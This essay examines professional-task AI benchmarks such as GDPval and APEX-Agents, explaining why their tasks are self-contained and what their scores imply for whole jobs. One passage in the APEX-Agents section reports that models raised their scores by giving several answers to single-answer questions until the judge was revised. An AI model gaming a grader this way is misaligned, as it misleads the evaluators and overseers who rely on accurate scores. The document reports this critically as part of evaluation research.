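# Why professional-task benchmarks favour self-contained digital work, and what their scores say about whole jobs

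## What professional-task benchmarks ask and what makes a task self-contained

A professional-task benchmark is a set of graded tasks modelled on paid work in one or more occupations. Someone who does the work for a living turns part of it into an assignment, an AI model carries it out, and a grader marks the result. Older AI tests mostly resemble school exams, while these newer ones require something an employer would pay for, such as a spreadsheet, a legal memo or a nursing care plan. Their makers want an early indicator because figures on adoption and economic growth can trail a new technology by years or decades, whereas a model's abilities can be tested as soon as it exists.

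People disagree about whether high scores mean that models are close to doing whole jobs, and much of the disagreement is about the form of the tasks. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three professional-task benchmarks for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. They expect rising scores to go along with real usefulness, but they think the tasks are too self-contained for even a top score to mean that AI could take over a whole profession. A task is self-contained if a person or a model can complete it from its brief, its supplied files and public sources, without access to the workplace it came from.

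### GDPval and its grading

The widest of the three benchmarks is GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025 and named after gross domestic product. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues describe how they built it in *GDPval*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference. They took 44 mostly digital occupations with high total wages from nine large sectors of the US economy. They then recruited practitioners with an average of 14 years of experience to write 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in all. OpenAI has published 220 of these tasks, five per occupation. OpenAI's launch post, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), lists the occupations, which include lawyers, software developers, registered nurses, concierges, film editors and first-line supervisors of police.

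A GDPval task has a request, usually some reference files, and a deliverable, which is the file or text submitted for grading. The median task comes with one reference file and requires one file in return, though a few come with dozens of reference files. Patwardhan and colleagues report an average length of seven hours of expert work. Their table for the full set gives a mean of 8.6 hours and a median of four, with the mean raised by a handful of very long tasks, including one of 605 hours.

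For each of the 220 public tasks, experts in the task's occupation looked at the request and reference files and ranked unlabelled deliverables, some from models and some from a human professional. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model attempted every task three times and three experts judged each attempt, so a model's score is based on 1,980 comparisons. The main figure is the win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which the grader rates the model's deliverable as good as or better than the human expert's.

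The comparisons were not perfectly blind, because some models had recognisable habits. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Anthropic's Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The experts also didn't always agree with each other. Patwardhan and colleagues scored a model's win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and defined the agreement between two graders as one minus the absolute difference of their scores, averaged over deliverables. Human experts reached 71%. Two graders choosing "win" or "loss" at random would reach 50%, so expert agreement was less than halfway from chance to perfect.

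A loss can also mean several things. Other experts re-examined a sample of the deliverables with which OpenAI's GPT-5 had lost, and most often rated them "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic". In 23% of the ratings, the new expert preferred the model's work after all.

### Scores since 2025

At launch, the best of seven models was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, with a win-or-tie rate of 47.6%. The first version of *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) described this as "just over half" of the tasks; the conference version corrected it to "just under half". By February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties. That appears to be the most recent rate against human experts for a named model. In August 2026, *GDPval*, a leaderboard page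 by Mercor, a company that runs its own benchmarks, listed a top score of 79.9% on the public tasks without naming the model or the scoring method. The method matters because the public leaderboard, as Epoch AI explains, has separate metrics for wins and for wins plus ties, and GPT-5.2 Pro's scores on the two differ by 14 percentage points.

When ties count in the model's favour, a model that equals the experts scores above 50%. If a model and an expert are equally good and a share *t* of their comparisons end in ties, each wins (1 − *t*)/2 of the comparisons, and the model's win-or-tie rate is (1 + *t*)/2. With 14% ties, parity is at 57%. GPT-5.2 Pro scored well above that. Claude Opus 4.1 lost more than half of its comparisons, so it was below parity whatever its share of ties.

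The current standings for newer models come from GDPval-AA, a rerun of the 220 public tasks by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the procedure. Every model works inside the same scaffold, the software that gives it tools, files and a working loop. An AI judge then receives the task, the reference files and two models' submissions, and picks the better one. Artificial Analysis draws the judge for each match from a panel of three models, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The panel is mixed because the automated grader that Patwardhan and colleagues built on GPT-5 matched the human experts' judgments less closely when it graded OpenAI's own stronger models.

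The matches produce Elo ratings, a system from chess in which only the differences between ratings matter. Artificial Analysis fixes the scale by setting one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* had Claude Opus 5.5 in first place at 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. Each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points, so the order of the three is uncertain. Under the conventional Elo formula, a model rated *d* points above another should win 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their matches, counting a tie as half a win. Claude Opus 5.5 should therefore win about 82% of its matches against DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which it leads by 266 points, and about 51% against Muse Wonder Full, which it leads by nine.

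None of this can be converted into a rate against human experts, because the matches include no human work. The first GDPval-AA also used none, as Brand and Burnham point out. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in June that version 2 would use a human baseline, but version 2.1 is anchored to a model again. A rating of 1866 therefore supports the claim that Claude Opus 5.5 is among the best models at these tasks, but doesn't show how much better or worse it is than a professional.

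### One task: a quote for medical equipment

Brand and Burnham summarise a GDPval task in which an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must prepare a quote for a prospective client. The account manager has the client's request and an Excel sheet with pricing information. The quote must comply with certain World Health Organization standards, which the account manager should find by searching the web. The deliverable is an Excel file.

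Going by that description, the account manager would probably read the request, note what the client wants and in what quantity, and look up each item in the price sheet. They would then find the WHO standards through a web search and check the items against them. Finally, they would calculate the totals and lay out a file with the prices, quantities, totals and any terms a client would expect. A grader from the same occupation compares the finished file with one made by a human expert, and either prefers one or calls a tie.

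The account manager never has to call the client, consult a colleague or open the company's sales system. They have the right price sheet and send the file once. Any variant of this quote, such as one with an out-of-date price sheet, is an invented illustration and not a GDPval task.

### Five properties that are easy to confuse

A task like this has at least five separate properties, though people tend to sum them up in one word, such as "clean", "well-defined" or "self-contained". A small invented change to the quote can remove any one of them and leave the others mostly intact.

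| Property | Meaning | Invented change to the quote that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Digital | A person can do all of the work on a computer | The account manager must also pack and send a sample device |
| Fully briefed | The brief makes clear what result the client wants | The client writes only that a new ward needs equipment |
| Supplied with its materials | Whatever the brief leaves out is in the files or open to the public | The prices are spread over old emails and the sales system |
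| One-shot | One request, one result, with no questions, comments or second draft from the client | The client reads the quote and asks for a revised one |
| Done alone | Nobody else contributes to the result | A service engineer has to work out the cost of installation |

The definition of "self-contained" above includes three of these. The task must have a full brief, its materials must be in the files or publicly available, and it must not require a colleague, since colleagues are part of the workplace. A self-contained task can be physical, such as assembling a flat-pack bookcase that comes with all its screws and instructions. It can also involve several rounds of work, as when a client comments three times on a quote for which the account manager had every file from the start.

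Existing benchmarks can also have some of these properties without the others. APEX-Agents, another of the suites that Brand and Burnham review, has tasks from banking, consulting and corporate law in which the model must find the relevant files among duplicates and unrelated, half-finished projects. Finding the materials is part of the work, but the tasks are still one-shot and the model still works alone. Most GDPval tasks have all five properties, so it is hard to tell from a GDPval score alone which of them a model depends on.

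"One-shot" describes the exchange between client and worker, and a model may take many steps of its own in between. Artificial Analysis (2026) counted turns, each a message from the model plus any tool use, and found 24 per GDPval task for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its maximum effort setting, 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Claude Opus 5. A model can use these turns to search the web, run calculations, or open and correct its own spreadsheet, but it cannot ask anyone a question. The standing instruction in GDPval-AA reads "You cannot interact with the user during the task", and directs the model to make reasonable assumptions and record them.

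Two facts about GDPval seem to count against the claim that its tasks are self-contained. Only 67.7% of the tasks involve a reference file, so about a third consist of the request alone. Brand and Burnham also find that over half of all the tasks are research tasks that depend on live web access.

When a task comes without files, the brief usually contains the information needed. Artificial Analysis reproduces a brief that asks a touring band's audio technician to draw a one-page stage plan for the venues on the tour. In several hundred words, it covers who sings, who wears in-ear monitors, who likes a loudspeaker in front of them and what should come out of it, where the drummer's speaker stands (diagonally, at about ten o'clock), what extra instruments the bass player brings, and which microphones the technician can ignore because each venue's own crew will handle them. A technician would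 ordinarily know all this from having worked with the band. Because the brief includes it, another technician who has never met the musicians could draw the plan. For every GDPval task, a reviewer from the occupation had to confirm that a fellow professional could complete it with the context provided, which is close to the definition of a self-contained task.

A task that requires web research can still be self-contained, because public sources are open to anyone. A model can consult the WHO standards just as the account manager can, but it could not look up a private price list. Still, tasks that rely on the web are less stable than tasks that rely on a folder of files. Brand and Burnham found two public tasks whose web sources had become hard to reach, and they estimate that about 5% of the tasks assume a present date that is now in the past. One requires an analysis of the energy market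 in the first half of 2025 as though that period were still to come, but a model that can search the web today may find out what happened.

The briefs are harder to classify. Experts who graded GDPval's public tasks rated 89% of them well-specified and 8% underspecified, meaning that the brief omits or leaves ambiguous something a worker needs to do the task as intended. The standard for "well-specified" was the clarity and detail that people expect in real work, so these experts did not find the instructions unnaturally neat. This counts only modestly in GDPval's favour, because the experts judged finished instructions, and in an office somebody may have spent much of the week working out what the instruction should be.

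### Task, occupation and job

Arguments about these scores often shift from tasks to occupations and then to jobs. A task is a piece of work with a result of its own, such as the quote. An occupation is a category statisticians use to group similar workers. The standard description of US occupations is O*NET, a Department of Labor database that lists each occupation's tasks, skills and activities. Its entry for counter and rental clerks, for instance, has 16 tasks, including computing charges, explaining rental fees, greeting customers, inspecting rental items and preparing merchandise for display. A job is one person's position with one employer. It includes some of the occupation's tasks, as well as deciding which to do first, keeping up with the people involved and answering for the results. OpenAI wrote at the launch that most jobs are "more than just a collection of tasks that can be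 written down".

How much of an occupation GDPval covers depends on how finely the work is divided. The 220 public tasks involve 26 of O*NET's 41 general work activities (63%), which are broad headings such as analysing data. Patwardhan and colleagues count 208 of 1,470 specific tasks as covered (14%). Their claim that GDPval covers most work activities in its occupations refers to the broad headings, so it does not mean that the test includes most of what these workers do.

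A figure like 74% is a breadth score, which averages a model's results over tasks from many occupations. The launch results varied a good deal between occupations, with every model doing badly in some and several coming close to the experts in others. The public score for any single occupation rests on five tasks. That is enough to show that models can handle some of an accountant's work, but it is a weak basis for a percentage about accountants.

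A benchmark can favour self-contained work in two ways. Its makers can leave out whole tasks, such as sales calls or hospital visits. Or they can include a task but remove its surroundings, for example by asking for a quote without providing the client's payment history or the sales director's views on discounts. Leaving tasks out narrows what a score covers, though the score may still be accurate for the tasks that remain. Removing a task's surroundings can distort the score for that task. This probably raises the score in most cases, since the model is spared some work, but it could also lower it, because an account manager in an office can copy last month's quote or ask a colleague and a model in a test cannot. Adding more tasks would help only with the first problem. The second can be checked with a paired test, which runs the same task with and without one feature and compares the results.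 Patwardhan and colleagues ran one with shortened briefs, and GPT-5 did worse on them.

The limitations section of OpenAI's GDPval paper says that the benchmark excludes physical work and tasks that involve extensive tacit knowledge (what a worker uses but has not put into words), personal data, proprietary software or communication between people. It describes the included tasks as "precisely-specified and one-shot, not interactive", and acknowledges that "in real life it often takes effort to figure out the full context". OpenAI gives the example of a lawyer who might have to talk to the client before deciding that a legal brief is the right document to write.

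## How tasks are selected and which work is left out

OpenAI's team chose GDPval's tasks in stages, narrowing from the whole US economy to sectors, then to occupations, and finally to single pieces of work that a contributor could write down and hand over. The medical equipment quote passed every stage, but much of an account manager's other work would have failed at least one, for reasons ranging from budget to privacy.

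### From the economy to 44 occupations

Patwardhan and colleagues chose GDPval's occupations from the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024. These sectors range from real estate and leasing (13.8%) to information (5.4%) and together account for 75.7% of GDP. GDPval draws no occupations from sectors below the cut-off, which include construction, transport, farming, and hotels and restaurants. The researchers say that their budget could not cover every industry and that they plan to add more.

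They then assigned each occupation to the sector that employs the most people in it, and ranked the occupations in each sector by total wages. To be eligible, an occupation also had to be "predominantly digital". They used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to label every task that O*NET lists for an occupation as digital or non-digital, and weighted each task by averaging O*NET's ratings of how frequent, important and relevant it is. Digital tasks had to make up at least 60% of the occupation's total weight.

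An occupation with five equally weighted tasks would therefore pass the 60% threshold with three digital ones, and the other two would go untested. If only two were digital, the whole occupation would be left out, including those two tasks. Registered nurses, whose total pay is $323 billion a year, are included, which implies that GPT-4o labelled at least 60% of their weighted work as digital. Many nurses would probably dispute that. The researchers compared their digital shares with an established economic classification of work and found that occupations with higher digital shares score higher on non-routine cognitive work and lower on manual work. This is decent evidence that the measure ranks occupations sensibly, but weaker evidence that any particular occupation is on the correct side of the threshold.

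The benchmark includes the top five eligible occupations in each sector. Because occupations are ranked within sectors, the total earnings needed to qualify vary widely. Project management specialists, who earn $108.8 billion in total, placed fifth in professional services, while concierges qualified in real estate with $1.8 billion. Retail has only four occupations, presumably because no fifth one was digital enough, so the benchmark has 44 occupations rather than 45. The smallest of the four is private detectives.

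People in the 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. That total includes pay for non-digital tasks and for all the work that the later stages removed, so it measures the size of the occupations, not the value of the work that GDPval tests.

### From an occupation to a task

The recruited practitioners based the tasks on work they had done. OpenAI told them not to submit personal, confidential or proprietary material. According to Patwardhan and colleagues, when a task did contain such material, reviewers flagged it and the writer replaced it with realistic fictional data. A task that involves preparing a quote can therefore be included even if the real price list is secret, because the writer can invent another. Work that depends on real records is harder to adapt this way. An account manager who wants to know why a hospital stopped ordering needs that hospital's actual history,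 and an invented one contains only what its writer thought to include.

GDPval also excluded tasks that need proprietary software or communication between people. An OpenAI model screened each submission and flagged possible problems, such as work done mostly away from a computer, missing files, or a task that looked like five minutes of work. The writers could overrule it. The last of these flags meant that the selection was partly against easy work. Quick replies, small corrections and simple look-ups take up a good part of many office days, and GDPval has few of them.

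A task also had to end in a deliverable that a grader could compare with another, such as the quote, which is an Excel file. Suppose the account manager also spends an hour on the phone persuading an annoyed client to stay, and decides not to bid for a contract that would have lost money. Each may be worth more to the company than the quote, but neither produces a file, and nobody could grade the decision without knowing what happened later. This requirement therefore excludes some work that is entirely digital and involves no private data.

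OpenAI's automated grader can handle even fewer tasks. It has no internet access and can run only Python, so the researchers marked 12 of the 220 public tasks as ungradable by machine, though human experts can still grade them.

### Why the reviewer's check makes tasks self-contained

Every task went through at least three human reviews, with an average of five. A generalist checked it against the project's requirements. A reviewer from the same occupation then judged whether it was representative and confirmed that someone else in the occupation could complete it "with the provided context". A third reviewer worked with the writer until the task was good enough. The writer revised the task after each round of comments.

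That reviewer knows the trade but has probably never worked in the writer's office. If a brief relies on something only the writer's colleagues would know, the reviewer can't do the task and has to send it back. The writer can then add the missing fact to the brief, put it in a file, or give up on the task. The approved tasks are therefore self-contained, even if the original work depended on knowledge from the writer's workplace.

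A poster by Patwardhan and colleagues shows one such task. A concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii must write a procedure for booking stays under the "hale club", a secondary membership for people buying or building a home there. The deliverable is a branded PDF for the concierge team. The brief explains the hale club, one supplied file lists the reservation steps, and another contains the screenshots. At the club, someone would first have to learn the steps, by asking around or making a few reservations, and then take the screenshots in the booking software. Because the files include both, the remaining work is to organise, write and lay out the document.

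Self-contained tasks give the model, the human expert and the grader the same information, so when the model loses, the likely reason is that it did worse work. If the expert knew the club and the model didn't, the model could lose for that reason alone. A grader who has never seen the club can also check the PDF against the list of steps.

The check also makes the test repeatable. In the launch evaluation, seven models attempted 220 tasks three times each, for a total of 4,620 attempts. If the models had been able to question a client, OpenAI would have needed the client to be equally helpful and reveal the same amount each time. Because the brief and files were fixed, Artificial Analysis could rerun the tasks a year later on newer models.

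There are good reasons for this design, and OpenAI isn't alone in using it. Brand and Burnham describe GDPval's tasks as providing "only necessary information", and they say the same of the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark built from real freelance projects. The drawback is that the work of gathering that information is finished before the test begins.

Experts rated the representativeness of GDPval's tasks at 4.43 out of 5 on average, but they were judging only tasks that had been written and submitted, so the score doesn't measure how much of each job the tasks leave out. An account manager can truthfully call preparing a quote typical of the job even if it takes up one morning a week.

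### How much of the work GDPval covers

GDPval's public tasks cover 63.4% of O*NET's general work activities (26 of 41) but only 14.15% of the specific tasks (208 of 1,470). The gap arises because Patwardhan and colleagues count a category as covered once a single GDPval task falls under it, and a few hundred varied tasks will fall under most of the 41 broad headings. One spreadsheet that analyses sales covers "analysing data" for all 44 occupations, while hundreds of specific tasks that also involve analysing data stay uncovered.

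The size of the public subset also limits the lower figure. The 1,470 tasks are probably those of the 44 occupations, since O*NET as a whole has well over 10,000. That would be about 33 per occupation, and GDPval's five public tasks per occupation involve between four and five of them. The full set of 1,320 GDPval tasks presumably involves more. But most GDPval tasks involve several O*NET tasks, and the 220 public ones involve only 208 different O*NET tasks, so they must overlap a lot.

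The claim to cover most work activities therefore holds for the 44 occupations taken together. The introduction to the GDPval paper goes further, saying the full set was "sourced to cover" most work activities "for each occupation". A pooled figure can't confirm that, because it could be high even if no single occupation was well covered. For example, accountants' tasks might cover one half of the headings and nurses' tasks the other half.

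Both percentages are based on counts of tasks, not working time, so a task that someone does every hour counts as much as one they do once a year. The researchers used O*NET's frequency ratings to decide which occupations were digital, but not to weight the coverage figures.

### The same pattern across 43 benchmarks

GDPval covers more kinds of work than most other benchmarks. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) maps 43 benchmarks with 72,342 task instances onto O*NET. Each benchmark tests agents, which are models that act step by step in an environment such as a web browser, and includes at least some tasks that resemble paid work.

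The researchers sorted the tasks by field of work and by what a worker does. For fields, they used O*NET's 23 job families and the occupations within them. For what a worker does, they used the same 41 work activities as GDPval, which they call skills. GPT-5 read the text of each task and labelled it with every field and skill that applied. To save money, the researchers mapped a sample of 10,288 tasks, drawing more from a benchmark in batches of five until new ones added almost no coverage. People checked some of the labels. The main text and the appendix describe this check differently, but both report about 90% agreement with the model.

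Together, the 43 benchmarks covered 13 of the 23 job families (56.5%) and 35 of the 41 skills (85.4%). GDPval alone covered 11 job families (47.8%) and 24 skills (58.5%), and no other benchmark covered more of either. The other 42 benchmarks therefore added only two job families. GPT-5 identified the 24 skills in 220 GDPval tasks, where OpenAI had counted 26. The small difference suggests that the figure is roughly right, though it depends on who does the labelling.

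The benchmarks cover some fields far more than others. Most of the effort goes into computer and mathematical work, mainly programming, though computer and mathematical occupations account for 7.6% of US employment. Wang and colleagues estimate that management is 88% digital and legal work 70%, but management receives 1.4% of the benchmark examples and legal work 0.3%. Total wages don't explain the emphasis either. *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work*, a summary of the study, puts the annual wage bill at $563.6 billion for computer and mathematical occupations and $1,326.3 billion for management.

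Benchmark tasks also concentrate on two skills, "getting information" and "working with computers". Weighted by their importance in each occupation, these skills make up 3.1% and 2.4% of employment. Very few of the tasks involve interacting with other people, which is part of nearly every job.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to "methodological convenience". Researchers prefer fields in which they can state the task in words and verify the result easily. Software is the obvious example, because a program either passes its tests or fails them. The explanation is plausible and fits GDPval, where the need for a brief and a gradable file shaped the selection even though OpenAI had set out to cover the economy. But the study provides evidence only that the imbalance exists. Programmers build most of these benchmarks and may also just be choosing the work they know.

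The percentages describe the emphasis across benchmarks better than the total number of tasks, because a benchmark with 16,833 tasks contributes only 300 to the sample. A skill counted as covered may also be barely tested. Wang and colleagues warn that a task can be relevant to a kind of work without capturing its real scope, context or complexity.

### What missing work does to a score

Some simple algebra shows how much the missing work could matter. Let *c* be the share of all the work that a benchmark represents, and *s* the share of that work at which the model succeeds. Let *u* be its success rate on the rest, which nobody has measured. Its success rate over all the work is then

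*cs* + (1 − *c*)*u*.

Since *u* can be anything from 0 to 1, the overall rate lies between *cs* and *cs* + (1 − *c*). For illustration, if *c* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.8, the model succeeds at 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 of all the work within the measured part, and the unmeasured part could add between 0 and 0.7, so the overall rate is between 0.24 and 0.94. Nobody has measured *c* for GDPval, and neither 14% nor 63% can be used as its value, because *c* should be a share of hours or wages.

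The width of the range is 1 − *c*, so it doesn't depend on the score. If the model improved until *s* was 1, the range would be 0.30 to 1, which is just as wide. Only wider coverage or some knowledge of *u* can narrow it. For instance, if a fifth of the work is physical and the model can do none of it, the upper limit in the first example falls from 0.94 to 0.74.

A benchmark score isn't quite *s* either. A win-or-tie rate counts every loss to an expert as a failure, even if the work is good enough to use. The published tasks may also not represent similar ones. Mercor has extended GDPval with its own tasks and reports lower scores on them for all five models it lists. Claude Opus 5 scores 85.6% on the original public tasks and 62.9% on the extended benchmark, and Gemini 3.7 Flash drops from 85.2% to 57.8%. Claude Fable 5 has the lowest score of the five on the public tasks, 78.6%, and the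 highest on Mercor's, 65.3%.

Mercor's tasks may be harder, its grading may be stricter, or developers may have tuned their models to tasks that have been public since 2025. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which, and Mercor has an interest in the answer because its business is supplying AI labs with experts and evaluations. Even so, a gap of this size matters less than coverage. If both of Claude Opus 5's scores are treated as success rates and *c* is 0.3, using the lower score moves the bottom of the range from 0.26 to 0.19, but the range is 0.7 wide.

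A benchmark score *s* overstates a model's success rate across all the work only if the model does worse on the work the benchmark leaves out. If the benchmark covers a share *c* of the work and the model's success rate on the rest is *u*, its overall rate is *cs* + (1 − *c*)*u*, and the score exceeds that rate by (1 − *c*)(*s* − *u*). With *s* = 0.8, *c* = 0.3 and *u* = 0.3, the overall rate is 0.45 and the overstatement is 0.35. With *u* = 0.8, there is no overstatement, however little the benchmark covers. The score is also an overstatement only when someone reads it as a claim about all the work, and it can still be accurate as a result on 220 tasks.

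There is some evidence that *u* is lower than *s*. GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI shortened the briefs, and the work left out often comes with a poor brief or none. Patwardhan and colleagues also found that the 2025 models' win rates were highest on tasks of up to two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer, which suggests that models would do worse on work that runs over months. But the same finding suggests that they would probably do well on many of the five-minute jobs that the screening discouraged, perhaps better than on GDPval itself, which would raise *u*.

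*u* is therefore likely to vary a lot between kinds of missing work. The algebra also depends on the benchmark's version of a task being as hard as the original. If the concierge's real task includes finding out how reservations work, *s* is too high even for the work that counts as covered.

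## Context that is scattered, private or never written down

In GDPval's medical equipment task, the account manager starts with a client's request and a price sheet. A real account manager also has years of old emails, a sales system, colleagues and memories of earlier deals, any of which may hold information that changes the right price.

### Three kinds of missing context

Suppose a former sales director promised this hospital a 10% discount two years ago, and the only record of the promise is one email. The discount is an example of scattered context, which is written information spread across many files, messages and systems and mixed with irrelevant material. The account manager is allowed to read the email, but first has to suspect that it exists, find it, and then check that no later message cancelled the discount.

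Suppose also that the hospital paid its last three invoices late, and that only the finance department is allowed to open its payment record. This is private context, which is information that only some people are allowed to read. The record may be easy to find and understand, but the account manager doesn't have permission to open it. Benchmark makers have the same problem on a larger scale, because outsiders can't see most of what is in a company's systems.

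Finally, suppose the account manager senses that this buyer will reject any quote with a separate charge for training. The buyer has never said so, but the account manager has picked it up from small reactions over several years and might struggle to explain it. This is tacit knowledge, which a worker uses but hasn't put into words and may not be able to. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was that people recognise a familiar face among thousands but usually can't say how.

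The economist David Autor applied this to automation in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014). Programmers of conventional software have to spell out every rule, so they cannot automate work whose rules nobody can state, even when people find it easy. Autor described two ways around this. Engineers can simplify the machine's surroundings, for example by laying out a warehouse to suit robots, or they can use machine learning, in which a system infers the rules from examples of what people do.

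Both apply to the quote. The writer of a GDPval task simplifies the surroundings by putting everything the model needs into the brief and the files. A model with access to a hundred of this buyer's accepted and rejected quotes might infer that the buyer dislikes training charges, even if nobody had said so.

The way to supply missing context depends on its kind. A better search can find the discount email, but only the finance department can open the payment record, and only the account manager or a long series of examples can convey what the buyer will accept. A fact can also change from one kind to another. If the account manager writes a note about training charges and saves it in an old project folder, their tacit knowledge becomes scattered context for whoever takes over the client.

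### Why a tidy folder does part of the work

When a task comes with one price sheet, someone has already decided that this is the right sheet and that no other document matters. The selection is also a hint, because a worker who sees no discount letter in the folder can reasonably charge the list price. In a full archive, there might be a discount letter that the worker hasn't found.

To get the discount right from the archive, a model would have to infer that there might be one, find the email, determine that the promise is still in force, and combine it with the price sheet. If it completed each step 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete all four only 66% of the time, even if it calculated totals as well as before. These figures are illustrative, but they show how a model could do well with selected files and much worse when it has to search the whole archive.

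According to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, similarly objects that each GDPval task gives the model every detail it needs, while in real jobs gathering the context is a large part of the effort. The objection applies more to employees than to freelancers. Brand and Burnham think a clean folder is fairly realistic for the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, since a freelancer normally starts with little context. They add that all three benchmarks they reviewed lack wider business context, such as a company's policies, processes or strategy.

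### Finding the right files in APEX-Agents

Mercor's APEX-Agents benchmark restores some of the work of searching for information. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams of professionals spent five to ten days acting out each of 33 projects in investment banking, management consulting or corporate law. They took roles such as partner or analyst, and one expert played the customer. They sent emails, did research, and produced spreadsheets, reports and slides. The material from each project became a "world" with an average of 166 files, along with applications such as mail, chat and a calendar.

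Other parts of the design are closer to GDPval. Experts wrote 480 tasks, 160 for each profession, and each prompt specifies the output the agent must produce. The agent can't ask questions. Vidgen and colleagues switched off web search, so every fact the agent needs has to be in the world it is given.

Brand and Burnham summarise a task in which the agent must decide whether a data breach exposed personal data as defined by the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The files include details of the breach and articles about the GDPR, but also an unrelated client's documents and privacy laws from outside the EU, so a careless agent could write a fluent answer based on the wrong law.

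Experts wrote a rubric for each task, with four criteria on average, and an AI judge decides whether each criterion is met. The agent passes only if it meets all of them. In January 2026 Vidgen and colleagues ran each of eight models eight times on every task. The best average pass rates were 24.0% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and 23.0% for GPT-5.2, a difference that was not statistically significant. The models were not reliable across repeated attempts. GPT-5.2 passed 40.0% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts, but no model passed more than 13.4% of them all eight times.

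Experts who had not worked on the tasks completed a sample of 96, taking an average of 1.37 hours per task, though they found minor problems in about 10%. The task writers could test drafts on leading models and then make the tasks harder, so a 24% pass rate doesn't mean that models would fail three-quarters of ordinary banking or legal assignments. Brand and Burnham also suspect that the scaffold, with its many specialised tools, held the models back.

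Mercor revised the benchmark in September. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reports that models had been raising their scores by giving several answers to questions with only one right answer. The old judge checked only whether the right answer was among them, whereas the new one gives no credit for such hedging. Mercor also cut the set to 240 tasks and made them clearer, which raised scores overall.

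The table below also uses two sources for November 2026. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* is the company's leaderboard page, and Artificial Analysis' *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark* gives results from a separate implementation of the test.

| Date in 2026 | Test and source | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Original tasks, Vidgen and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% |
| February | Original tasks, Brand and Burnham | Claude Opus 4.6 | 30% |
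| By June | Before the revision, Mercor | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.6% |
| September | Revised tasks, Bennett and colleagues | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% |
| November | Mercor's leaderboard, Mercor | Gemini 4 Carbon | 84.2% |
| November | Separate implementation, Artificial Analysis | Qwen4 Max | 59.1% |

The rise from 24.0% to 49.6% came before the tasks changed, so it probably reflects real improvement, though hedged answers may account for some of it. Developers could also have trained on the original tasks and rubrics, which have been public since January. The later increase reflects both better models and clearer tasks. The 84.2% may also be a different measure. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* describes the average share of criteria met as the main ranking metric, while Bennett and colleagues ranked models by full passes.

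Scores also depend on how researchers run the models. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), a study of the tools that office agents use, cautions against comparing its absolute scores with Mercor's, because Mercor sets models to maximum reasoning and uses a newer version of the applications. Two testers did get similar scores for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Artificial Analysis measured at 47.1% and Mercor at 49.6%.

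Mercor also licenses more than 50,000 tasks from the same network of experts to companies that want training data, and a benchmark on which models do badly helps advertise those tasks. It developed APEX-Agents with Box, which stores companies' documents, and Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers. Box and Harvey would both benefit if customers came to see searching through files as the hard part of office work.

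### How errors change as models improve

APEX-Agents' pass rates don't show whether an agent missed a file or misread it. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) has better evidence, from a benchmark with a much larger archive. AA-Briefcase has 91 tasks in four projects, covering data science, product management, banking operations and heavy-industry strategy. Each project runs over several simulated weeks, and together they have nearly 2,000 source files, including exports with more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages. Some of the sources contradict each other. The agent has to produce deliverables such as financial models and board presentations.

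Artificial Analysis grades each deliverable against a rubric of pass-or-fail checks on whether the model followed the instructions, found the hidden requirements and reached the right conclusions. It also compares the deliverable with another model's, once on the quality of the analysis and once on the quality of the presentation. It combines the three results into one Elo rating.

At the launch in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest pass rate on the rubric checks, but it passed every check on only 3% of tasks, about three of the 91. On 31 tasks, no model scored above 50%. Passing every check is a strict standard, since a model with a 70% chance of passing each of ten independent checks would pass all ten only 2.8% of the time. Claude Fable 5 could therefore have done a lot of useful work and still made some error in almost every deliverable, and a client may care about either.

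The weaker models failed mostly at basic execution. They missed relevant files, submitted unusable work or submitted nothing. The stronger models more often produced a deliverable that left out some requirements, including ones hidden across the source files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* calls these quieter failures, in which a model meets the obvious requirements but misses details that appear only when several sources are combined.

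In the quote example, a weak model might use last year's price sheet, and the account manager would probably notice. A stronger model might find both the current sheet and the discount email, but miss a chat message that limited the discount to large orders. Its quote would look finished but have the wrong total. The account manager would have to repeat much of the search to catch the mistake.

Artificial Analysis reports each type of error as a share of a group's errors, so when basic failures become rarer, the others make up a larger share even if their number stays the same. This change in the mix therefore doesn't mean that stronger models make a larger number of subtle errors. Incorrect or unfinished analysis remained common in every group, as did formatting errors.

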